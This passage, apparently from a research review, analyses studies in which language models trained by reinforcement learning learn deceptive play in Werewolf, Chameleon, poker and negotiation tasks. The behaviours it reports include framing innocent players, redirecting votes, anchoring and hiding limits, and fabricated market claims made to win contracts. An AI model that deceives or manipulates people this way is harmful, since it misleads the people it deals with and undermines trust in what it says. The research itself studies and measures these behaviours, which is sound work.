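Reinforcement learning changed the kind of deception the model used. He and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label every public speech by the trained model's team. The labeling model was given each player's role and private information, but not how long the speaker had been trained or who won. The researchers checked a random sample of 40 labels by hand, and all 16 that concerned framing or white lies were correct.

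| Share of the hidden side's speeches | Untrained | Fine-tuned | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States a game fact it knows to be false (Undercover excluded) | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tells a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

For a werewolf, framing an innocent player is safer than lying about a fact. The other players can check a claim about how somebody voted, but nothing in the record of the game can disprove a claim that somebody's behaviour seems suspicious. A reward for winning was enough to teach the model to favour framing over factual lies. This preference carried over to a test outside the games, in which the model played an assistant with something to hide.

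These percentages describe the model's behavior and don't measure its skill. Between updates 180 and 240, the share of speeches with a false accusation kept rising while the hidden side's win rate against Gemma fell by 10 points.

The model also picked up the habit of copying other players. In one Chameleon game, the first player gave the clue "wool", and the Chameleon, which spoke last, repeated it. In the discussion, a citizen accused another player, Laura, whose clue had been "south". The Chameleon repeated the accusation almost word for word, and all five players voted against Laura, who was innocent. After 120 updates, 45% of the hidden side's speeches were close copies of something an opponent had said. By update 240, this had fallen to 3%.

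Copying hides ignorance well if the other players don't notice it. Gemma's players didn't challenge it in this game, but a group that treated repetition as suspicious would have caught the Chameleon easily. Copying could therefore produce a large gain against one opponent and none against another, though nobody has tested whether it explains the gap between Gemma and Qwen3.8.

The majority side mostly learned to coordinate. In Werewolf, after 180 updates, the share of the Seer's speeches that announced an inspection result rose from 35% to 63%, and the share of rounds in which the villagers voted unanimously rose from 35% to 64%. Copying helped here too. In one game, the villagers repeated their Seer's speech, including a complaint that others were targeting a player called Shirley. Shirley repeated it as well, referring to herself by name, and the four of them voted out a werewolf. This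 teamwork depends little on who the opponents are, which may be why it worked against both.

The model got worse at withholding information, which the majority must do in Chameleon. Imitation had taught the citizens not to give the secret word itself as their clue. They gave it only 5% of the time after fine-tuning, but 20% of the time after 180 updates of reinforcement learning. Chameleon was a held-out game, so they were never penalized for this in training, and two of the three training games had rewarded the majority for being more open.

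### Ratings in other kinds of games

He and colleagues also entered their models in a tournament of 17 games against nine other models. In hidden-role games, the versions trained with reinforcement learning were rated higher than the fine-tuned versions by 122 Elo points for Qwen3-1.7B, 71 for Qwen3-4B and 62 for Qwen3-32B. A gain of 71 points would raise a model's win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 60%. The models had trained on half of the hidden-role games, so these figures combine the effects of practice and transfer.

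Outside that family, only bargaining, in which players divide a pile of tokens, improved significantly, and only for the smallest and largest models. In the earlier *SocialGym* tournament, He and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens. A model that learned only to refuse such offers would gain rating points without misleading anyone.

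Results in the bluffing games did not change significantly, which fits the expectation that practice at telling a plausible story helps little in games like Liar's Dice, where much depends on the odds. This also counts against the idea that the training produced a general skill at deception, since the hidden side had practised misrepresenting its position in thousands of games.

### Reading other players and influencing them

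A werewolf has to work out what the other players believe and change how they vote. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call these abilities social reading and social influence, and trained them separately in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*.

In six hidden-role games, they first used the same kind of reward as He and colleagues, based on whether the player won or lost. One player learned, taking different roles from game to game, while fixed models played the other roles. The average reward equals the share of games won, and the results were erratic. In Werewolf, it climbed to about 88% during training but ended at about 38%. In Avalon it rose from 23% to 39%, and in Spyfall it stayed around 40% for most of the training. The best result was about 63%, in Secret Hitler, a game with formal elections and policies.

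The model's reading of hidden roles improved much more reliably once the reward measured it directly. The model read part of a game's transcript and named the hidden roles, and the reward depended on how many it got right. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf, and the Werewolf gain recurred in four separate runs. These are scores on the training task, so they don't show transfer. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that one of the Avalon curves is a placeholder for an unfinished run.

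The model did learn one role from wins and losses alone. In Avalon, the evil side can still win after losing the missions if its Assassin correctly identifies the player called Merlin. When the model always played the Assassin, its rewards rose steadily while its messages got shorter. It often just agreed during the discussion and focused on the final guess. A model can thus win more often in an evil role by reading other players better, while hardly trying to persuade them.

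The experiment on influence comes closest to training deceptive skill. It used One Night Werewolf, in which a player called the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does. The model played the Minion, chose an innocent target, and earned a reward when the other players voted for that target instead of the werewolf. The share of votes for the target rose for all five models, but unevenly, by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B, 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B four times, the gains ranged from 7.0% to 26.3%.

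A second influence task isolated the effect of the message. The other players voted on a proposed Avalon team, read the trained model's message, and voted again. Training raised the rate at which the group reached the model's target decision by 10.6% to 21.3%, depending on the model. But the model could be arguing for either side, so much of this persuasion may have been honest.

Trying to influence other players can also backfire if a model is bad at working out who is on which side. Zhang and colleagues prompted untrained models playing the good side in Werewolf to plan how they would influence the other players. Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%, presumably because it was persuading others to vote for the wrong players. When they also prompted it to keep track of who was probably a werewolf, its win rate was 34%.

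Finally, they combined both rewards and trained the whole good side at once. In nine-player Werewolf, its win rate rose from about 10% to over 95%. The trained team then played 100 games against each of nine models playing the werewolves, and won between 72% and 96% of them. Zhang and colleagues give no results for the untrained team against those nine models, so it is unknown how much training improved the win rate against them. They didn't run an equivalent test with a trained werewolf team.

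### Training on questions about beliefs

Deceptive skill could transfer from one game to another if training makes a model generally better at tracking what others believe. Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, tested whether reinforcement learning can produce this improvement without games. Their model answered questions about stories and conversations in which some characters miss part of what happens.

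An earlier version, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the detailed results. Training Qwen2.5-7B on yes/no questions about a set of conversations raised its score on such questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. When asked to list the characters who knew a certain fact in the same conversations, the trained model scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% before training. On a new set of stories, the untrained model scored 59.2%, and seven models with different training scored between 56.9% and 61.8%.

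Sarangi and Salam conclude from another result that a trained model had instead found patterns in the stories, which all came from templates. Some stories involve nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Ben thinks. The untrained model did worse as the nesting got deeper, scoring 65.8% at one level and 34.2% at four. The model trained on one, two and three levels scored 73.3% at one level and 94.2% at four, though it had never seen four-level stories. If it were reasoning through the beliefs, four levels should be the hardest.

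By contrast, *TOM-RL* (2025) reports that a 7B model trained on 3,200 such questions generalised to unseen datasets. The model's score of 84.5% on the nested-belief stories is weak evidence for this, given what Sarangi and Salam found with the same stories. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* also reports that models can score up to 99% on some of these tasks by exploiting accidental patterns, and that questions about beliefs are especially vulnerable to this. The claim about unseen datasets conflicts with Sarangi and Salam's findings. Their 2026 version reports that gains on new datasets do occur, but at unpredictable points in training, and that gains on one new dataset do not extend to others. A researcher who stopped training at a favourable point could therefore easily find generalisation.

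### Do the findings conflict?

A reward for winning improved play in the study by He et al., but Zhang et al. found that such a reward didn't work reliably. Part of the difference may come from measurement. He et al. tested each version of their model on the same 720 starting positions, while Zhang et al. tracked the average reward during training, which also varies with the roles assigned. He et al. also started from a model that could already imitate winning players, and trained it alongside teammates of the same standard. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them explain the different results.

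Sarangi and Salam's result is easier to reconcile with the majority side's success. A villager facing a new opponent still has to listen, name a suspect and vote with the others. Their model failed when the form of the question changed. The form also changes between Werewolf and a game like Liar's Dice, where the ratings didn't improve or decline either. The improvement in bargaining is harder to reconcile with their result, unless it came from something simpler than tracking beliefs.

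The studies don't contradict each other on deception, because only He and colleagues tested a trained hidden side against a new opponent. They found no gain from reinforcement learning. The Minion in the influence experiment learned to redirect votes, but only among the models it trained with. Testing that Minion against the nine opponents that faced the good side would show whether rewarding influence directly teaches a more general skill. The test would also need a control, such as a model trained only as a villager, because villagers also learn to accuse other players and win votes.

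## Transfer to and from poker

Practice at lying should help less in poker than in the other domains, because bluffing in Kuhn poker depends on how often a player bluffs and involves no words. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, and tested each model on the other two games. Negotiation training did not help at poker. Poker training helped at negotiation, but tic-tac-toe training helped just as much.

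### Training by self-play

In Simple Negotiation, two players hold resources such as wood and gold, which each of them values differently. They make offers and counteroffers, and each tries to end up with the more valuable holding. A player could gain by lying about what a resource is worth to them. But a player who values wood at 5 and gold at 15 can also do well by refusing to give one gold for two wood, whatever the other player says.

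The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has no training in following instructions. It played both seats in every game, and the prompt told it which seat it had. The winner's reward was 1 and the loser's −1, with 0 for a draw. Because one seat is often better than the other, the training program kept a running average of the rewards for each seat in each game:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × reward

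score = reward − average

By the end of a run on all three games, the first player was winning 62.4% of the self-play games. In a single game with that win rate and no draws, the first player's average reward would be about 0.25, so the first player would score 0.75 for a win and −1.25 for a loss, while the second player would score 1.25 for a win. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost nothing after 200 training steps.

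### Between poker and negotiation

| Wins against Gemini-2.0-Flash | Kuhn poker | Simple Negotiation | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.5% | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 24.4% | 30.5% | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 48.5% | 28.7% | 81.6% |
| Trained on Simple Negotiation | 16.8% | 39.1% | 82.8% |

The number of games behind each figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper gives 512 games for each test on an unseen game, but the current version gives no number. The earlier version also names the smaller Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite as the opponent for the poker and negotiation figures. If each figure comes from 512 games, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two figures is about 5 or 6 points, before counting variation between training runs.

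The model trained on negotiation won 16.8% of its Kuhn poker games, 4.7 points less than the untrained model and 7.6 points less than the model trained on tic-tac-toe. The drop from the untrained model could just barely be due to chance. All three models did worse than random play, which won 31.3%, so an untrained model could gain about 10 points by playing at random, without learning anything about bluffing.

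Illegal moves probably caused these low scores. At the start of the run on all three games, the average self-play game lasted 1.69 moves, although nobody can win at tic-tac-toe before the fifth move. Most of these early games probably ended because a player wrote something the game could not accept, which counts as a loss. After 128 training steps, the average game lasted 7.63 moves.

In the other direction, poker training raised the win rate at negotiation by 13.1 points, which is 1.8 points less than the 14.9-point gain from training on tic-tac-toe, the control. The gain from poker is therefore not evidence that bluffing helps a negotiator, although, given the margin of error, poker could still have an advantage of up to about 4 points over tic-tac-toe.

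Poker training did not give the model an advantage over tic-tac-toe training in Liar's Dice, another bluffing game, where players make rising claims about all the dice on the table while seeing only their own. According to the earlier version of the paper, the untrained model won 16.7% of these games, the poker model 24.9%, the negotiation model 12.3% and the tic-tac-toe model 31.4%. A model trained on all three games won 51.4%. This larger gain may come from the variety of the training rather than from practice at deception, since the paper did not compare this model with one trained on three games without hidden information.

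The model's written reasoning suggests that poker taught it to calculate expected values. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn poker, and the share labeled as calculating expected values rose from 15% to 78% during training. In one example, the model holds the jack and faces a bet. It calculates that calling would lose 2 chips and folding only 1, so it folds. This calculation is sound, involves no deception, and would also be useful in a trading game.

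In another example, the model's reasoning about its opponent is wrong. It has the jack again and decides that betting might exploit the other player's "aggressive calling pattern". But a bluff wins only if the opponent folds, so a player who calls too often is a bad target for one.

### A game about lying

In Truth and Deception, which tests lying more directly, the Deceiver tries to mislead the Guesser, who asks questions before choosing a statement. The tic-tac-toe model's gain was 95% as large as the poker model's and 91% as large as the negotiation model's, so most of the improvement doesn't come from learning to deceive.

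An instruction-tuned model with no training on these games won 75.5%, so any model that can follow the instructions and hold a conversation can achieve much of the improvement.

The score also combines skill at guessing with skill at deception. Because Liu and colleagues chose the starting player at random, each model probably played both roles. A model that won every game as the Guesser and half its games as the Deceiver would score 75% overall. The few points that separate the poker and negotiation models from the tic-tac-toe model are within the margin of error. Even if the difference is real, it could come from better guessing.

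The negotiation model's small lead in games between the trained models is better evidence that its training taught something relevant. All the players had been through self-play training, so none could gain much just by knowing the format. If its 55.8% win rate also comes from 512 games, the margin of error is about 4 points, so luck in the games is unlikely to explain the lead.

The negotiation model's lead may come from practice at conversation rather than from better lies. Unlike the tic-tac-toe model, it had practised making offers to another player, and it may also have asked better questions as the Guesser. The poker model, which had practised bluffing without talking, had no such lead. A fairer test would compare the negotiation model with one trained on a cooperative conversation game, and would score the two roles separately.

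### From a small poker game to a larger one

Skill at one form of poker should transfer more easily to another. Liu and colleagues took the model trained on all three games and tested it on a version of Kuhn poker with five cards instead of three. It won 50.1% of these games, compared with 53.9% with three cards. A model trained to imitate expert games fell from 43.6% to 28.6%, not far above the untrained model's 21.9%. Self-play evidently taught the model something about the game that still applied with five cards, though part of that was how to make legal moves.

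Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a larger step in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker or Mini Hanabi, then tested it on Leduc Hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting, with a shared card revealed between rounds. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints. It is a particularly good control because it involves hidden information and guessing what others mean, but the players share a score and have no reason to deceive.

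Unlike simpler methods, this training credits each move only with the rewards that come after it, and it compares each result with the average for the same seat. Yuan et al. also trained versions without one or the other of these features. An illegal move loses the player 10 points and ends the game, while a player can win at most 2 chips in a hand of Kuhn poker.

The scores below are normalised returns, on which higher is better, averaged over the two seats.

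| Score at Leduc Hold'em | Full method | Credit for the whole game | One average for both seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 43.0 | 44.8 | 50.5 |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 63.0 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Trained on Mini Hanabi | 46.2 | 51.3 | 50.4 |

Training on Kuhn poker seemed to transfer to Leduc poker under the full method, but not under two other versions that differ from it in a single feature. With the full method, the poker model did best, 16.8 points ahead of the Hanabi model and 20 ahead of the tic-tac-toe model. In both other versions, it came last by at least 13 points. If each figure comes from one training run, as seems likely, some of the reversal may be chance.

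Playing Kuhn poker better also did not mean playing Leduc better. The poker model trained with credit for the whole game averaged 56.8 at Kuhn, compared with 50.8 for the full method, but scored half as much as the full method at Leduc.

Even the full method's result shows little about bluffing. Yuan and colleagues tested their models over 1,000 games against either a search program or an equilibrium strategy. The poker opponent was presumably the equilibrium strategy, the natural choice for a game with hidden cards, and how often a model bluffs makes no difference against such an opponent.

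Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker has the jack. An equilibrium opponent always calls a bet with the king, and calls a third of the time with the queen. The average result of a bluff, in chips, is

½ × (−2) + ½ × (⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2) = −1

Checking, and then folding if the opponent bets, also loses 1 chip. A player who always bluffs with the jack therefore does as well as one who never does. Only plain mistakes, such as calling with the jack, do worse against this opponent. Likewise, in Leduc, all choices that are part of an equilibrium strategy do equally well. The poker model's lead at Leduc probably means that it made fewer such mistakes, and is almost no evidence of how well it would deceive a fallible opponent.

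Another model, trained on all three games (poker, tic-tac-toe and a cooperative game), improved by 28.7% at Leduc, the largest gain Yuan et al. report on a held-out game. It is unclear which of the three helped.

Training against a fixed expert instead of through self-play had a more drastic effect. The resulting poker model still scored 76.2 and 15.6 in the two seats at Kuhn poker, close to the self-play model's 79.0 and 22.5. But it scored zero at Leduc and the other four games. A model that had only learned the wrong strategy should still score something, at least in the cooperative games, so the zeros suggest that this one could no longer produce legal moves outside Kuhn poker.

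Yuan and colleagues also put their models into a debate system, where one copy challenges another's answer to a maths or science question. The system's average accuracy rose from 72.5% with the untrained model to 74.5% with the poker model and 75.0% with the tic-tac-toe model. Training on poker again gave no advantage over training on a game without hidden information. This kind of debate is a poor test of deception, because it is scored on whether the final answer is right, not whether a debater can mislead a judge.

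### Rewarding more general reasoning

A model trained only on results may learn rules that apply to one game, such as "the king beats the queen". Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to encourage reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. They used the same three games and starting model as Liu et al., and had GPT-4 grade the model's written reasoning. The grades changed the score that each game contributed to training:

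new score = game score × generality + 0.2 × development

Generality runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the reasoning uses abstract ideas, such as expected value. Development runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning builds on earlier turns and adapts to the opponent. A win that would normally score 0.75 counts half as much if its generality is 0.5.

The held-out games were Snake, Pig Dice and Truth and Deception. Only the last involves deception, and none is a form of poker or bargaining. In Truth and Deception, the new model won 80% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a model that Feng and colleagues trained with the original method won 72%. They report 10 matches per game, which cannot produce a 72% win rate unless the figure averages several rounds. Even with 50 matches for each model, the margin of error on this 8-point difference would be about 17 points.

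Their transcripts are more informative. In one hand of Kuhn poker, the untrained model held the jack, wrote that it had the king, and bet. A researcher counting bets with the jack would record a bluff, but the model had misread its card. In a negotiation, it held ten wood worth 5 each and ten gold worth 15 each, and gave the total as 20 instead of 200. A model like this can improve greatly at both games just by learning to read its card and multiply.

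The trained model's reasoning sounds more expert but still contains errors. When it held the jack, the model wrote an "Expected Value Analysis" in which folding loses nothing and calling risks 2 chips. If the 2 chips include the ante, folding loses 1. The model still made the right decision, but the grades depend on using the language of game theory as well as on using it correctly. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on a poker forum had a similar weakness.

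### Reusing an algorithm and reusing a trained model

Success at both poker and negotiation can mean that one training algorithm works in both games, or that one trained model does. The algorithm is the procedure that produces a policy, which is the trained model's way of choosing its moves. Only testing the same policy in a new game can show that deceptive skill transfers.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm worked well across games. A model trained on Kuhn poker gained 27 points at Kuhn poker, and one trained on negotiation gained 23.5 points at negotiation. The policies the algorithm produced did not carry over between games in the same way, and the model trained on negotiation scored 16.8% at poker.

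A learning algorithm can carry over more easily than a trained policy because it learns from results in each new game. It needs only a set of rules and a reward. If a poker player trained this way bluffs too often and its opponent learns to call, the lost chips push its policy towards bluffing less. A policy trained on negotiation hasn't had that correction, so it starts poker with only the behaviour that earned it good trades.

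ReBeL and Student of Games each used one algorithm for poker and other games, but their developers trained it afresh for each game. Language models make it easier to test whether a trained policy transfers, because the same model can attempt any game that fits in a prompt. They also make it easier to confuse a policy that transfers with an algorithm that works when retrained for each game. Training a good bluffer and a good negotiator with the same algorithm does not show that either could do the other's task.

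A third case is training one model on several games, as Liu et al. did with tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and negotiation. Their combined model won 53.9% at Kuhn poker and 33.2% at negotiation, compared with 48.5% and 39.1% for the models trained on those games alone. Neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. But if the total amount of training was the same, the combined model had only about a third as much practice at each game. Matching the poker specialist would then suggest that the other games helped, although the help could have come from tic-tac-toe as easily as from negotiation.

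## Transfer to and within negotiation

Training models on other kinds of games has produced little evidence that deceptive skill carries over to negotiation. Hidden-role training improved bargaining in two of three models, perhaps only by teaching them to refuse bad offers, and poker training improved negotiation no more than tic-tac-toe training did. Transfer between negotiation tasks can be much larger, but it occurs mainly when the tasks have the same structure, and most of what the models are known to have learned is ordinary haggling.

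### Six tasks and six trained models

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained six copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each on a different task. They then tested every copy on all six:

- Deal or No Deal: two players divide books, hats and balls, which each of them values differently.
- CaSiNo: two campers divide food, water and firewood, and each has private priorities.
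- Job Interview: a worker and a recruiter agree on five terms, including salary and workplace.
- Craigslist: a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item.
- Marketplace: a buyer with a private reservation price haggles with a seller who also has one.
- Calendar: an assistant arranges a meeting with someone who prefers different times from the assistant's user.

Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend only on the final terms. In the price tasks, the score is the share of the bargaining range that a player captures. For a Craigslist buyer, it is

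score = (listing price − agreed price) / (listing price − buyer's target price)

A buyer who hopes to pay $209 for an item listed at $275 scores 0.5 by paying $242, and 1 by paying $209 or less. Marketplace uses the range between the two reservation prices instead. In the first three tasks, the score depends on how the result compares with a fair and efficient agreement. In Calendar, it depends on how much the user likes the chosen time. The reward includes no measure of honesty.

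Each model learned from these scores through reinforcement learning, but the two price models first went through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone had failed on Craigslist because the untrained model almost never opened with a low offer, so it could not learn that low offers lead to better scores.

The next table gives the change from the untrained model's score, in hundredths.

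| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Job Interview | Craigslist | Marketplace | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | +7.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 | −3.6 | −2.4 | +6.9 |
| CaSiNo | +1.4 | +2.7 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +3.0 |
| Job Interview | +2.7 | +3.5 | +11.5 | +1.0 | −1.3 | +7.2 |
| Craigslist | −1.9 | +1.8 | −3.2 | +26.5 | +31.7 | −3.5 |
| Marketplace | −2.5 | −1.2 | −10.8 | +18.4 | +66.4 | −3.3 |
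| Calendar | +2.4 | −0.2 | −16.8 | −15.1 | −0.2 | +23.9 |

Transfer between Craigslist and Marketplace was far larger than between any other pair, in both directions. Craigslist training added 31.7 points at Marketplace, more than it added at Craigslist. Learning the format probably does not explain this, because the other four models had also practised making offers in conversation, and all four scored slightly lower at Marketplace than the untrained model. Those four models are a rough control, although they too had private information to protect.

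Training on Job Interview transferred most widely, improving scores on four of the other five tasks. On CaSiNo, the model trained on Job Interview did at least as well as the model trained on CaSiNo. Training on CaSiNo changed no other score by more than 3 points. Hua and colleagues conclude that training on structurally isolated games does not transfer, but training on Calendar lowered scores by 15 points on Craigslist and 17 on Job Interview.

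Many of the smaller changes may be noise. Scores from repeated tests of the same model typically had a standard deviation of 1 or 2 points, and new training runs would add more variation.

Some further evidence supports the gains on Calendar from training on Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo. When Hua and colleagues trained a single model on the tasks in sequence, it scored 0.62 on Calendar after the Calendar stage. Its score then rose to 0.76 during training on CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, without more Calendar practice.

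Most of the transfer from Craigslist to Marketplace came from imitation. A model trained only to imitate Craigslist negotiations scored 0.444 at Marketplace, compared with 0.174 for the untrained model and 0.491 for the model that also had reinforcement learning. But in He and colleagues' experiments on hidden-role games, imitation barely improved play on held-out games. Imitation may have helped more in negotiation because the untrained buyer was making a few obvious mistakes that examples could easily correct.

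### What the price models learned

The untrained Craigslist buyer opened below its own target price in 3% of negotiations. This rose to 71% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning. For the item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the average opening offers correspond to about $212 before training and $111 after it. By the fourth offer, the untrained buyer would have reached $239 and the trained one $210. Negotiators call it anchoring when an extreme first offer sets the point from which both sides move.

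The trained buyers also largely stopped revealing their private price information. Before training, 52.7% of the Craigslist buyer's messages mentioned its private target, and imitation training cut this share to 1.0%. In Marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its reservation price or budget, and training almost eliminated this. The buyer's average opening offer fell from 96% of its reservation price to 36%.

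These shared habits probably explain why training on either price task improved performance on the other. But Hua and colleagues mainly examined how each model behaved in its own task, so they did not directly observe the Craigslist model using the same habits in Marketplace.

Withholding a limit is different from lying about it. A seller who hears only an offer of $150 doesn't know the most the buyer would pay, but isn't mistaken about it. Silence deceives only if the listener draws a false conclusion from it. If a man sells a car without mentioning that the gearbox is failing, the buyer assumes it works, and the seller profits from the mistake. A buyer's silence about a limit rarely misleads sellers, because they expect it.

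A low opening offer is harder to classify. By the definition used here, an offer of $111 deceives the seller if it leads them to conclude that the buyer can't afford much more, but not if they treat it as a routine first move. An experimenter could test this by asking the seller to estimate the buyer's limit before and after each offer.

The Craigslist buyer made some false statements. Its instructions contain no information about the prices of similar items, yet the share of its messages that cited the market or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6% after imitation. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some of these references were fabricated, but they don't report how often the buyer made false statements or test whether those statements lowered the price. They also report that phrases such as "final offer" became more common, but didn't check how often the buyer then made another offer.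 Their scores therefore show that the buyer bargained better, sometimes using deception, but don't measure its skill at deception.

### Do deceptive strategies generalise better?

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that deception generalises across tasks, while honest strategies often fail outside the setting that produced them. In the experiments, two models compete for a client's contract. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer who would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days bids against a senior developer who needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise everything the client wants. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders write. Another copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with their private profiles and counts the deceptive claims.

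The bidders improve by rewriting their own instructions:

1. The model bids in a session of five rounds.
2. It reads the record and works out why it won or lost.
3. It writes a new strategy, which becomes part of its instructions.

The model never changes. Some bidders receive no guidance on what kind of strategy to write, others are told to win at all costs, and others are told not to lie.

Ying and colleagues tested whether strategies developed in one scenario generalised by counting how often they won in nine others. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-Max won all nine with strategies written under guidance to deceive, while Qwen3-Max won 67% with a strategy written under guidance to be honest. Bidders without a revised strategy won between 11% and 22%.

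The new scenarios differ from the old one in subject, such as the industry, but the game is the same. Two bidders with private profiles try to persuade the same client, whose instructions never change. Transfer from the old scenario to the new ones is therefore nearer than transfer from Werewolf to Avalon.

The client's instructions also make deception easy to reuse. The client is told to judge from the conversation alone, and one of the criteria is whether the bidder "explicitly promise[d]" to meet the requirements. Nobody checks the promises, and the client never meets the bidder again. In every scenario, a bidder can therefore promise whatever the client asks for. An honest bidder has to find a real advantage in each new profile, which may not contain one.

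The honest strategies were also probably not honest in practice. All the bidders in this comparison were allowed to misrepresent their profiles, including those then advised not to lie. Under the honest guidance, Gemini and Kimi-K2 made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders with no guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as "rhetorical intensity", although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. A smaller share of these bidders' turns contained deception, but both groups in the comparison still deceived.

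The sample is also small. All the win rates above are multiples of one ninth, so each might come from just nine contests. In that case, a difference as large as nine wins against six would arise by chance about one time in five. The researchers ran everything three times, so the difference would be more convincing if the rates combine all the runs.

The low starting point has another problem. In the contests where each bidder sent only one message, the first bidder won about 7% of the time and the second about 3%, averaged over six models. The client was supposed to choose one of them, so the two rates should add up to 100%. Ying and colleagues do not explain why they add up to only about 10%. If the client often rejected both bids, the revised strategies may have worked partly by getting the client to accept a bid at all.

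The result therefore shows that one written strategy can work in many versions of the same contest, which is the same kind of evidence that the playbook experiment in *SocialGym* provides. The strategy could have made the bidders more willing to deceive, better at deceiving, or better at writing the kind of bid that GPT-4o accepts. The models were already very willing to deceive, since they made at least one false claim in 84% or more of the single-message contests even without explicit permission to deceive or a revised strategy.

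### A new subject with the same kind of deal

Skill gained by training a model's weights transfers less reliably, even when only the subject of the negotiation changes. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of the open model Gemma 4 as sellers in eight commercial settings, such as a job offer and a company acquisition. They withheld a ninth, the sale of a used car, from training. Each deal had seven to ten terms. The two sides wanted opposite things on some terms, such as price, but on others they might want the same thing or care to different degrees. The reward was the deal's value to the seller, with a penalty for failing to agree.

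In testing, the sellers faced two buyers that had not appeared in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The next table shows the gains over the untrained models, in hundredths of the score. The learning rate controls how far each update changes the model, and the higher rate was three times the lower one. The figures for all settings include the used-car sale.

| Model size (effective parameters) | Lower rate, all settings | Lower rate, used cars | Higher rate, all settings | Higher rate, used cars |
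|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | +0.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | +5.9 |
| 4.5 billion | +2.3 | −0.3 | +8.9 | +4.2 |
| 12 billion | +6.3 | +3.2 | +7.6 | +2.0 |
| 31 billion | +7.8 | +0.8 | +8.0 | +0.6 |

Only two of the eight gains on used cars are distinguishable from zero: 3.2 points for the 12-billion model at the lower rate, and 5.9 points for the smallest model at the higher rate. With 128 car negotiations for each version, the margins of error are roughly 3 to 5 points, so the test could have missed real gains. Tabacof and Joglekar had planned to double the number of negotiations if the result for the largest model was unclear, but did not do so because of the cost.

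The drop for the largest model is too big for that explanation. Its gain on used cars was probably no more than about 4 points at either learning rate, compared with about 8 across all settings. It may have had less room to improve on cars, since the untrained version already scored 0.638 there, compared with 0.542 overall.

These sellers also learned anchoring. After training at the higher rate, the 12-billion model proposed specific terms in its first message in 77% of negotiations, up from 2% before. If the buyer had accepted those terms unchanged, the seller would have scored 0.74 on average. Tabacof and Joglekar looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and they can't tell whether it caused the gains. The 4.5-billion model improved the most but opened this way only 21% of the time. The study includes no count of false statements, so even the two clear gains on used cars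 are evidence of better selling but not necessarily of better deception.

### Lying and getting a good deal

How often a model lies is a poor guide to how well it negotiates. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate cases from a business-school course, with each other and with students who had just taken the course. They measured each side's share of the surplus, the value a deal creates beyond what both sides would have had without it.

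In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 played the buyer and took an average of 60.3% of the surplus, leaving the students 39.7%. The students did better in 40 negotiations over a job with seven terms, averaging 53.8%, though their lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant. They had received coaching on this kind of negotiation immediately beforehand. All the negotiations in both groups ended in a deal.

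Neither result shows that GPT-5 gained anything by deceiving the students. Zhu and colleagues found that when models negotiated with each other, lie rates varied widely among strong negotiators. Grok-4 got competitive deals with a lie rate of about 11%, compared with about 34% for GPT-5.2 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus. A one-unit increase in the difference between the two lie rates was associated with an extra 3.23 percentage points. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, the gap in lie rates between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 would correspond to less than 1 percentage point. Zhu and colleagues call the association strong, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but on this reading it is very small. It also doesn't show that lying caused the better deals, because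 models that lie more may differ in other ways.

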